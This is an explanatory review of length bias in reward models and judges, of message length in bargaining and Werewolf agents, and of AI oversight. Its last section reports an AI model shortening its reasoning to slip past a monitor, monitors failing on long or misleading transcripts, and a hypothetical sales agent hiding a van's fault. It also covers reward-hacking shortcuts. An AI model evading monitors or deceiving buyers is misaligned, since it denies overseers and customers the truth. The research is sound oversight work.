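
Setting the length term to zero leaves −0.4, or a 40% chance. The model looked better than the baseline only because it wrote more.

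Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when concise and 64.3% when detailed. The correction changed these figures to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rankings' correlation with those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

A model could exploit the correction by cutting short answers that would probably lose. The regression might then attribute those losses to length and remove them from the score. To prevent this, the researchers limited how much the regression could attribute to length, so that it would attribute poor results to the model's quality first.

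This method assumes that the evaluator doesn't want to measure the effect of length. That is reasonable for padding, but less so for persuasion. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed people's minds more when they had room to make more claims, and scoring them as if they had written short messages would hide that advantage.

The correction in the last column of the reward-model table works inside the reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers before giving it a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction, **p**, that roughly represents verbosity. For a new answer with the list **h**, they removed the part that lies along this direction before the model calculated its score:

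**h** corrected = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

This recovered most of the lost accuracy on verbose solutions for three of the four newer models, while accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy returned to chance, which confirms that it had relied mostly on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The researchers also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing the bias made much less difference here than in the deliberately lopsided pairs.

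Another option is to choose a scoring method that gives less credit for padding. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward model that infers the instruction from the answer alone and gives a higher score the closer the inferred instruction is to the original. Extra words raise the score only if they are on topic. The researchers saw no growth in answer length when they trained models with it.

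### When fixing one bias creates another

A length penalty subtracts points from the reward for each word or token. The early penalties that Singhal and colleagues tried often failed. In two of three settings, the model's reward stopped improving during training. In the third, answers became shorter, but automated judges preferred them to answers from ordinary training only 44% of the time.

A penalty can also succeed in shortening answers while causing damage elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models and this adjusted score:

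adjusted reward = reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four copies of the model at each setting. As λ rose, several things changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
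| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Confidence and accuracy barely changed in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked.

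Stated confidence may have risen because hedging takes words. If λ is 8, cutting ten tokens of hedging, such as "I'm not sure, but I think", saves 0.8 points. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models chose the correct answer an average of 22.6 percentage points less often when it expressed uncertainty. The penalty and the reward model therefore both encouraged the trained model to sound confident.

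Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still reinforces whatever most easily raises the score, so reducing the reward for one shortcut can push the model towards another. They prove that a fixed set of test answers can't rule this out. Their proof describes four models that start training from different points, with the same reward model and correction. Every test on the fixed answers gives identical results for all four, but after training, the correction works cleanly in one, works with a side effect in another, replaces the bias with a different one in the third and removes something useful in the fourth. Developers therefore have to examine what the trained model writes, including features that the correction didn't target.

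One published correction adjusts reward scores according to answer length. Across all the questions in AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are normally used to choose between answers to the same question. When researchers looked at each question separately, the corrected scores of all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers. For three of the four, this bias was stronger than the original one.

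These results can differ because some questions need longer answers than others. "Explain how a clutch works" needs more words than "What year was this van made?", so a correction based on answers to both questions can misjudge how much length matters among answers to either one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different models or select among their answers, then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user).

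### How much models overwrite

Many models write far more than a simple question requires. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Some are nearly meaningless, such as a row of dots, and need only a request for clarification. Others can be answered with a single fact or one line of code.

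For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered sufficient:

excess = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

They measured length in characters. If the sufficient answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell" (13 characters), a 113-character answer has an excess of 100. They took each model's median excess for each of the three types of prompt, then averaged the medians.

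| Model | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest average of the 76 models and GLM-4.5 the highest. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but release date accounted for only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). The published ranking stops at December 2025, so it omits the strongest models of late 2026.

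The ranking does not support the idea that terse models are more capable, since an old and much weaker model came first. A single figure for verbosity can also mislead. GPT-5, for example, had a median excess of 9 characters on factual questions and 273 on unclear prompts. Letting a model reason first had no consistent effect on the length of the visible answer. It halved DeepSeek V3.2's average excess but tripled Qwen-Plus's.

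YapBench measures overwriting but doesn't show that reward models caused it. It would also make a poor training target by itself, because a model that said nothing would rank first. An answer that is too short gets the same perfect score as one of exactly the right length, and Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct because they reasoned that almost any model could answer the prompts.

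### What this could mean for agents that bargain or debate

None of these studies trained agents to negotiate or debate, so the effect on such agents is an inference. The effect depends partly on what the developer rewards. A reward based only on the negotiated price has no length bias, because it doesn't take into account how many words the agent used to reach that price. Length bias becomes a risk when a reward model or automated judge scores the messages themselves.

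The van buyer's offer has an eight-word version and an eighty-word version that mentions the clutch and the rival listings. If the scorer gives both the same score for quality but adds 0.004 points per word, the longer one scores 0.29 points higher, which gives it a 57% chance of winning the comparison. Over many rounds of training, the buyer's agent could learn to explain every offer. Some explanations would help, but the scorer would also reward those that needlessly reveal how keen the buyer is on the van.

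A scorer that favors short messages would reward the agent for withholding information. The agent might leave out the rival listings, or skip the question "Would you fit a new clutch if I paid more?" That question adds ten words now, and any benefit comes several messages later, so a scorer that rates each message separately would penalize the length without crediting the benefit. If the agent were selling, the easiest thing to leave out might be a fault in the van.

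A length penalty might also make the agent more or less firm, and there is some evidence for each. The agent might drop its hedges and sound more certain, as the small Llama model did. Or it might concede more readily, because agreeing usually takes fewer words than objecting. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing conflicts in which Reddit users thought they were at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in their training experiment.

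Debate is more exposed to length bias than bargaining because an automated judge may decide who wins. Since a long wrong argument can sway some model judges, an agent trained to persuade them could learn to write more whether or not it is right. A judge that prefers short answers wouldn't necessarily help, because correcting a false claim often takes more words than making one.

Researchers could test these predictions by training copies of the same bargaining agent with the same reward for the final price. One copy would also get a small bonus for length, another a small penalty, and a third neither. Researchers would compare the prices, the number of failed deals and how often each agent revealed its limit or hid a fault. Rewarding price alone would avoid the length bias, but it would also reward a buyer who lies about the clutch.

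## Measuring strategic skill in agents that write at different lengths

Suppose an evaluator ranks bargaining agents by having an automated judge score their transcripts for "strategic quality". Two agents each buy the same van for 4,000 pounds, one with eight-word offers and the other with eighty-word offers. They have done equally well, but a judge with a length bias will score one of them higher, and a developer who picks that agent will be choosing it for its writing style rather than its negotiating skill.

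In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a model judge read pairs of negotiation transcripts and chose the one more favourable to the buyer, considering the outcome, the budget and the product's features. Because the outcome is only one of these considerations, style can still affect the verdict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) instead measures success by game results, such as how efficiently the agents shared resources, and uses a judge's labels only to help explain those results. The researchers ran the judge on all 720 games and checked its labels against human labels on 40 rounds.

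Counting wins instead of grading transcripts keeps the judge's taste in style out of the measurement, but an evaluator can still draw the wrong conclusion about length.

### A reversal

Suppose two models each play 100 games. Strong model A usually writes short messages, and weak model B usually writes long ones.

| | Wins with short messages | Wins with long messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
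| Weak model B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Both | 62 of 100 (62%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The overall win rate is higher in games with short messages, but each model wins more often when it writes long ones. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens here because model A played 80 of the 100 games with short messages, so the win rate in those games mostly reflects A's ability. If both models were weighted equally, the win rate would be 50% with short messages and 60% with long ones.

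Both comparisons are useful, for different purposes. A developer deciding how B should write needs the comparison within B. For someone facing an unknown agent from this pair, a short message is good evidence that the agent is A, because A writes briefly in 80% of its games and B in 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4. In this example, brevity is associated with skill even though both models win more often when they write at length.

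The comparison within each model doesn't prove cause and effect either. A may write long messages mainly in games where it has a strong position to explain. The samples are also small, and two fewer wins would have lowered A's win rate in long-message games to 70%.

### Other confounders

A confounder is something that affects both message length and success, and so creates a misleading link between them. In the example, it is the model. An evaluator with enough games can allow for several confounders at once by fitting a formula such as:

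result = model + role + stage + language + *b* × length

Here *b* is the difference in results associated with each extra word, with the other variables held constant. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar formula to compare the wording of wolves and villagers in 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games. Twelve models played, each with its own style, so the researchers adjusted for the model as well as length.

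Role can mislead an evaluator even more. In these games, the seer has inspections to report and an ordinary villager has none. A simple text classifier could tell the wolves' side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy, but this may reflect differences in role rather than deception, because the same kind of classifier could tell villagers from special-role players on their own side with 89.8% accuracy. Cui and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers. Similarly, a van seller may write more than a buyer only because the seller has to describe the van.

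The stage of the game matters because only survivors speak in later rounds. If players write more on day three, they may have changed their style, or the quieter players may already be dead. The stage can also affect grading, since Sanayei and colleagues found that how well models ranked arguments varied with where the arguments appeared in the debate. Comparing players' first messages largely avoids these problems.

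Length limits hide differences between agents. The platform that Cui and colleagues used cut every speech off at 240 characters, and 1,199 of the 5,404 speeches had at least 235. An agent that would otherwise write 250 characters would look almost the same as one that would write 2,000. The Elimination Game's word limits cause a similar problem.

A length limit can also change which models look capable. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found 115 test problems on which small models beat large ones, then told seven models to answer briefly. On the maths problems, the small models went from leading by 13.1 percentage points to trailing by 7.7. On the science problems, they went from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9. Their lead on reading questions barely changed.

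These tasks have no opponent, and the two reversals come from only 13 maths and 11 science problems. Hakim also selected the problems because large models did badly on them with the usual instructions, so almost any new instructions might have helped. Still, an evaluator who imposes a word limit should check whether the ranking changes without it.

### Language and repeated games

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) shows how much message length can depend on the setting. Pairs of agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, a game where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. They played either one round or ten, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In the games with communication, each agent sent the other one message before every choice.

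The table gives the average number of characters per message in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the agents didn't know how many rounds they would play:

| Language | Llama 4 Maverick, one round | Llama 4 Maverick, ten rounds | GPT-4o, one round | GPT-4o, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 273 | 562 | 213 | 418 |
| English | 341 | 651 | 274 | 521 |
| Vietnamese | 352 | 723 | 310 | 582 |

Messages were about twice as long in repeated games as in single games. Buscemi and colleagues see this as a sign of more strategic or collaborative communication. But they also found that messages became much longer between the first round and the second, then levelled off from the third. Part of the difference may therefore arise because a single game has only a first round, when the agents have no earlier moves to discuss. Comparing single games with the first round of repeated games would help to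 show how much.

GPT-4o's messages in repeated games were 39% longer in Vietnamese than in Arabic. The researchers think this probably reflects the languages themselves, partly because written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels. They warn that anyone who treats length as a sign of strategy needs to account for such differences. One way would be to translate the same messages into each language and compare the lengths.

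Language is a confounder only if it also affects results. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *The Language of Bargaining* that it can. They ran 4,320 negotiation games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, keeping the rules and incentives the same. In one game, the first player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the second refuses. The second player accepted 93.1% of the time in English and 84.4% in Gujarati. First offers averaged 43.3 units out of 100 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi.

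In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick wrote its longest messages in Vietnamese and also had its lowest average penalties there. Within Vietnamese, though, its penalties were higher when the agents could send messages than when they couldn't. Pooling the three languages could hide this and make longer messages look helpful.

Other details of the game affected the two models differently. When the agents knew the number of rounds in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o wrote less in all three languages, while Llama wrote more in Arabic and English. The researchers also told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. In single games, selfish pairs of both models wrote less than cooperative pairs. In repeated games, selfish pairs wrote less with Llama but more with GPT-4o (503 characters, compared with 454 for cooperative pairs).

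### Designs that separate length from skill

Four designs can help, and each leaves a different question open:

| Design | What it deals with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by outcome | A grader's taste in style | Whether length or ability produced the result |
| Capping length | Differences in ability, if the same model plays with and without the cap | Whether the lost words or the lost content mattered |
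| Padding or trimming | Differences in content, if the rewriter preserves it | Whether the rewriter changed something else |
| Replaying from a saved point | Differences in how the game had gone so far | Whether the replays differ by chance |

Outcome scores work best when they cover several games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks ten models by their results, and the models' earnings in its contract negotiation put them in a similar order (a correlation of 0.82). But claude-fable-5.1, fifth overall, came first in a board game and between sixth and eighth in three card games. A study of whether skilled models write less could therefore get a different answer from each game. Length-controlled scoring doesn't solve this problem because it corrects judges' verdicts, and outcome scores don't use judges.

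A length cap on its own changes more than length. When AI persuaders were capped, for instance, they also made fewer claims and replied more slowly. Lengthening arguments has the same problem, since Ko and colleagues' three-paragraph arguments had room for more reasons than their one-sentence ones.

Rewriting comes closer to changing length alone, but a model asked to change one thing often changes others. *Beyond Survival* (2025) condensed Werewolf dialogue into summaries that kept the players' claims and votes, and had people check the summaries. The summaries also left out commands, so they changed the tone as well as the length.

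Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting each text twice. In one test, they measured whether a reward model gave film reviews different scores for starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They had added typing errors to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. The researchers then had the model rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6:

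original − first rewrite = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

second rewrite − first rewrite = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The first comparison wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second gives the right answer because neither text has errors. When Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

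Their method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions. That is a risky assumption for length, because a model is likely to drop details when it shortens a text and invent them when it lengthens one.

Replays have a different weakness, because a statement that leads to a win isn't necessarily better than one that leads to a loss. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) returned to 11 saved voting decisions in games of Mafia. They continued each game once with the voter's original statement and once with each of 19 alternatives, for 220 continuations in total. After one decision, the villagers won with 3 of the 20 statements, but not with the original. However, some alternatives changed the vote as well as the wording, and the villagers might have won some games with the original if the researchers had replayed it 20 times. Karpov and colleagues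 acknowledge that measuring a statement's effect requires repeated controls.

### The Werewolf rewriting experiment

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined rewriting and replays with such controls. Seven agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, played each game of Werewolf. An agent first chose what to say in a structured form, such as "recommend that player 2 vote to execute player 1". The model then turned this into a sentence, which the researchers could rewrite without changing the agent's choice.

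They played 30 games and saved each one at the start of every day. They then replayed each day several times for every living player, rewriting that player's speeches throughout. This gave 289 combinations of player and day.

One set of replays varied vocabulary and sentence structure. A "low" version used common words and simple sentences, a "high" version used rarer and more varied words, and a "neutral" version changed the wording but kept the original level. One speech accused a player of trying to "shut down the Seer's info" in the low version and of wanting to "stifle the Seer's information" in the high version.

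Another set varied politeness. The player was either blunt to everyone, friendly to everyone, or blunt to some and friendly to others depending on how much the player trusted them. With two replays of the unchanged text in each set, the total was:

289 × (3 + 2) + 289 × (4 × 2 + 2) = 4,335 replays

The model doesn't always respond to the same text in the same way. In replays with no rewriting, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. Without these replays as controls, the researchers could have mistaken this random variation for an effect of wording.

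The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Trust is a rating from 1 to 10 that players gave one another.

| Comparison | Extra votes changed (points) | Extra night targets changed (points) | Extra change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low against neutral | 4.2 (1.3 to 7.3) | 2.7 (−0.4 to 6.0) | 0.01 |
| High against neutral | 3.9 (1.2 to 6.5) | 3.4 (0.6 to 6.6) | 0.01 |
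| All blunt against unchanged | 1.0 (−0.9 to 2.8) | 2.3 (0.4 to 4.0) | 0.00 |
| All friendly against unchanged | −1.4 (−3.2 to 0.4) | 1.5 (−1.3 to 4.5) | 0.00 |

Four of these intervals exclude zero, but the researchers made 15 comparisons for vocabulary and 12 for politeness, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. They used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. With 15, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or about 0.003. The smallest for vocabulary was 0.009, so none of the vocabulary effects remained significant after the correction. None of the politeness effects did either.

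The evidence against an effect on trust is strong, because the intervals were very narrow. The evidence about votes is less clear, because the intervals still include effects of several points. Part of the apparent effect, though, arose because the neutral rewrites changed slightly fewer votes than the unchanged text did.

Li and colleagues varied vocabulary, sentence structure and politeness, but not length. They counted how many decisions changed, regardless of whether the changes helped the speaker, and each replay lasted only one day. Their method is a good model for a test of length, but that test would need to measure whether the speaker succeeded.

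### An equivalent experiment on length

The experiment could use a negotiation like the van sale, where the parties can trade a new clutch for a higher price. Researchers would save each negotiation at several points, then replay it to the end while rewriting all of one agent's later messages. For the eighty-word offer, the versions might be:

| Version | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | Everything |
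| Paraphrased | 80 | Everything |
| Trimmed | 40 | Everything |
| Padded | 160 | Everything |
| Offer only | 5 | "I can pay 4,000 today" |
| Offer with padding | 80 | The same offer, with filler |

Comparing the trimmed and padded versions would show the effect of length, since their content is the same. Comparing the paraphrased version with the padded offer would show the effect of content, since they are the same length. A word limit changes both at once. The short offer leaves out "That is final" so that the buyer is briefer without also being firmer.

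The main outcome would be the agent's gain from the negotiation, with an impasse counting as no gain. Researchers would also record the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. In Werewolf, they would continue each game to the end and record whether the speaker's side won.

Researchers could test whether brevity looks like skill by privately asking the opponent to rate the agent. MafiaScope questions players privately, using a copy of each player's conversation so that neither the questions nor the answers enter the game. In a test of 240 games, the mafia won 84 of 120 with this questioning and 89 of 120 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. People who hadn't seen the results could also rate the same messages.

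The researchers would need to replay the unchanged version several times to measure random variation. They would also keep the model, role, language and reply time the same across versions, and make sure that no word limit cut off the padded messages. Choosing the main comparison in advance, such as trimmed versus padded messages, would reduce the risk of finding an effect by chance.

They would also need roughly 1,600 independent games per version to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points in win rate, if an agent wins about half the time. Measuring gains in pounds might require fewer games, because it distinguishes a good deal from a barely acceptable one.

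The greatest threat is that trimming removes content. In the Werewolf experiment, 11% of speeches in the all-blunt setting failed the automatic checks twice, compared with 1.3% in the all-friendly setting. Most of the all-blunt failures happened because the rewriter had cut a reason. The instructions for blunt rewrites asked for plain, concise wording, so even mild pressure to be brief can remove a speaker's argument. People may also disagree about whether content has been lost. When two researchers checked 52 politeness rewrites, one thought that 46 had kept their meaning, while the other thought that only 37 had.

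A length experiment would therefore need a list of every claim, question, proposal and expression of doubt in the original message. People who didn't know the purpose of the study could check each version against that list. Even then, small changes in wording could matter. "I could stretch to 4,000" and "I can pay 4,000" make the same offer, but the first suggests that the buyer is near their limit.

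When a rewrite failed twice, Li and colleagues used the original text, which makes any real effect look smaller. A length experiment could instead leave the affected negotiation out of every version, but the results would then apply only to messages that a rewriter can shorten safely, which may already contain some padding.

### What each result would mean

If agents earned more with the trimmed messages than with either the padded or the paraphrased ones, brevity would have caused some of their success. If they did better only with the bare offer, the benefit would have come from withholding information. If they earned nearly the same with the trimmed and padded versions, with a narrow confidence interval, that would be good evidence that length alone doesn't matter in that negotiation.

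These replays can't show whether skilled agents naturally write less, because the researchers choose the lengths. Testing that requires unaltered messages from many agents, with skill measured in separate games so that winning a game can't affect the length of the messages being studied. Researchers would compare agents in the same role, language and stage of the game. If skilled agents were more likely than unskilled ones to write short messages, with a likelihood ratio clearly above 1 that also held for new agents, this would support the claim that brevity accompanies skill, even if trimming messages made every agent play worse.

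If observers rated the trimmed version of a message as more skilful than the padded one, that would support the claim that they take brevity as a sign of skill. They might do so whether or not the trimmed messages earned more. If the trimmed messages did earn more, and opponents conceded more to the agents they had rated highly, the belief that brevity shows skill might partly explain the higher earnings. Researchers could test this by telling some opponents that a program had set the length of every message at random.

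## Whether overseers should treat terse agents differently

Suppose an agent is selling a van for its owner, and the owner's files include an inspection report that describes a worn clutch. An overseer at the company that runs the agent reads its messages to buyers. One message says, "Drives well. 4,800 pounds, ready today." Another runs to three paragraphs and falsely adds that a garage replaced the clutch in March. The overseer can expose that lie by checking the report. The short message hides the same fault, but "drives well" is too vague for the report to contradict.

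The main argument for checking terse agents more closely is that overseers can compare a false statement with the facts, while an omission leaves them nothing to compare. Agents can also be vague at length, as the Among Us impostors were, but a six-word message has little room for checkable claims.

A terse agent may also do most of its thinking out of sight. NegoMate's opponents in the MIT competition couldn't read its long private analysis, but an overseer can often read an agent's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this visibility monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Overseers commonly use a second AI model as a monitor to read an agent's actions, its written reasoning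 or both.

The messages and the reasoning can differ greatly in length, and most research on monitoring concerns the reasoning.

### Short reasoning gives a monitor less evidence

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only the written reasoning, monitors that see only actions and outputs, and monitors that see everything. Each monitor had to answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score was:

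score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Monitors generally scored higher when the model wrote longer reasoning, and those that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When OpenAI compared long reasoning from both models, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion could shift Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning appeared to justify them independently.

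A task may have needed thought even if the agent recorded no reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve maths competition problems rated at about 31 minutes without writing any working, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded about half the time at that level. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

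Astra also wrote less when it knew a monitor was reading its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, since it rarely did so unprompted. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra about it. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught all of them. In a separate test of deliberate underperformance, simply telling Astra about the monitor made little difference.

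The first of those tests gives overseers a reason to notice when an agent's reasoning suddenly becomes shorter. But Astra may be generally brief without trying to hide anything. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company didn't intend this.

The problem may grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

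### What happens when training shortens the reasoning

Developers sometimes train models to reason briefly because every token takes time and money. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried three ways of doing this with three small models. The first cut the model off at a fixed limit. The second put a target length in the prompt and penalised the model for going over or under it. The third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

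The researchers then added information that might influence a model's answer, and asked a monitor that saw only the reasoning whether the information had influenced the answer. In some tests the information concerned the user's views. The monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08 after training, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest reasoning tended to begin by summarising the user's profile, which revealed the influence.

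Other tests added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but the strictest length target lowered it by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that were swayed by the misleading sentence, the monitor wrongly classified 40% as ignoring it, up from 6% before training.

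Word count was a poor guide to which models had become harder to monitor. Under the strictest target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than a Qwen3-8B model trained with a fixed limit, but scored 0.49 to the Qwen model's 0.83. The score depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning from its original length. An overseer might therefore learn more by comparing an agent with its own earlier transcripts than with other agents. This goes beyond the experiment, which compared models before and after training rather than one agent from day to day.

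Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer to a similar case:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If reading the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, the gain is 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. Training reduced the gain in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range. After training with a medium length target, it did so in 91% of samples and also predicted diabetes about a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, so the reasoning was no longer a reliable guide to its answers.

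*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that compressing a model's reasoning could lower its safety by up to 10 percentage points while improving other aspects of its trustworthiness. Developers who combine these effects into one score could miss the loss of safety.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that don't depend on length: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Twenty words that mention the worn clutch could cover the van agent's decision better than 2,000 that don't. The researchers warn that these measures suit ordinary reasoning and don't replace tests of models that are trying to evade oversight.

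None of these experiments tested whether agents that send short messages are harder to oversee. A bargaining agent can write ten pages of clear reasoning before sending a buyer six words, and its overseer could read that reasoning.

### Too much to read

Long transcripts, by contrast, can give overseers too much to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one evaluation in which AI research agents generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read them all. Axios cites a researcher who concluded, after analysing a security incident, that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without help from AI.

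AI monitors can struggle with long transcripts too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, the transcript looked the same whether or not there was a problem, so extra length didn't help and the monitors were right about 50% of the time. When the monitors had enough information to find the problem, two of them were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, so their short-session results didn't predict how they would do on longer sessions.

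A monitor built for long reasoning may work better on terse agents. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one by splitting long reasoning into overlapping sections, scoring each section and averaging the two highest scores, so that harmless text elsewhere wouldn't dilute a suspicious passage. They report that it still worked on compressed reasoning.

Longer explanations do not protect overseers if the extra text is misleading. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. An overseer who reads three reassuring pages about the van may be less suspicious than one who reads six words and opens the inspection report.

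### What a length flag would catch

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are harmful. The agents were terse in 30% of the harmful transcripts and 20% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That gives 202 terse transcripts, 6 harmful and 196 harmless. So 3.0% of the terse transcripts are harmful, compared with 1.8% of the rest (14 of 798).

An overseer who reads only the terse transcripts will therefore miss 14 of the 20 harmful ones. Reading 202 transcripts at random would find about 4 on average, so the flag finds 2 more. A stronger cue would do much better:

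| Share of harmful and harmless transcripts with the cue | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Harmful share of flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% (terseness) | 6 | 196 | 3.0% | 14 |
| 60% and 10% | 12 | 98 | 10.9% | 8 |
| 90% and 5% | 18 | 49 | 26.9% | 2 |

Even with the strongest of these cues, nearly three-quarters of the flagged transcripts are harmless, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. For most flagged transcripts to be harmful, a cue would need a likelihood ratio above 49. A contradiction between an agent's messages and its files might come close to that ratio, but terseness almost certainly wouldn't.

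The calculation changes if the overseer is short of time. Suppose a terse transcript takes 2 minutes to read and any other takes 20. Reading all the terse ones takes under 7 hours and finds 6 harmful transcripts, or about one every 67 minutes. Reading the rest takes 266 hours and finds 14, or one every 19 hours. It then makes sense to start with the terse transcripts, mainly because they are quick to read, and it would make sense even if terseness were no evidence of harm (a likelihood ratio of 1). But this assumes that the overseer can recognise harm from so few words, which may be difficult, as the van message shows.

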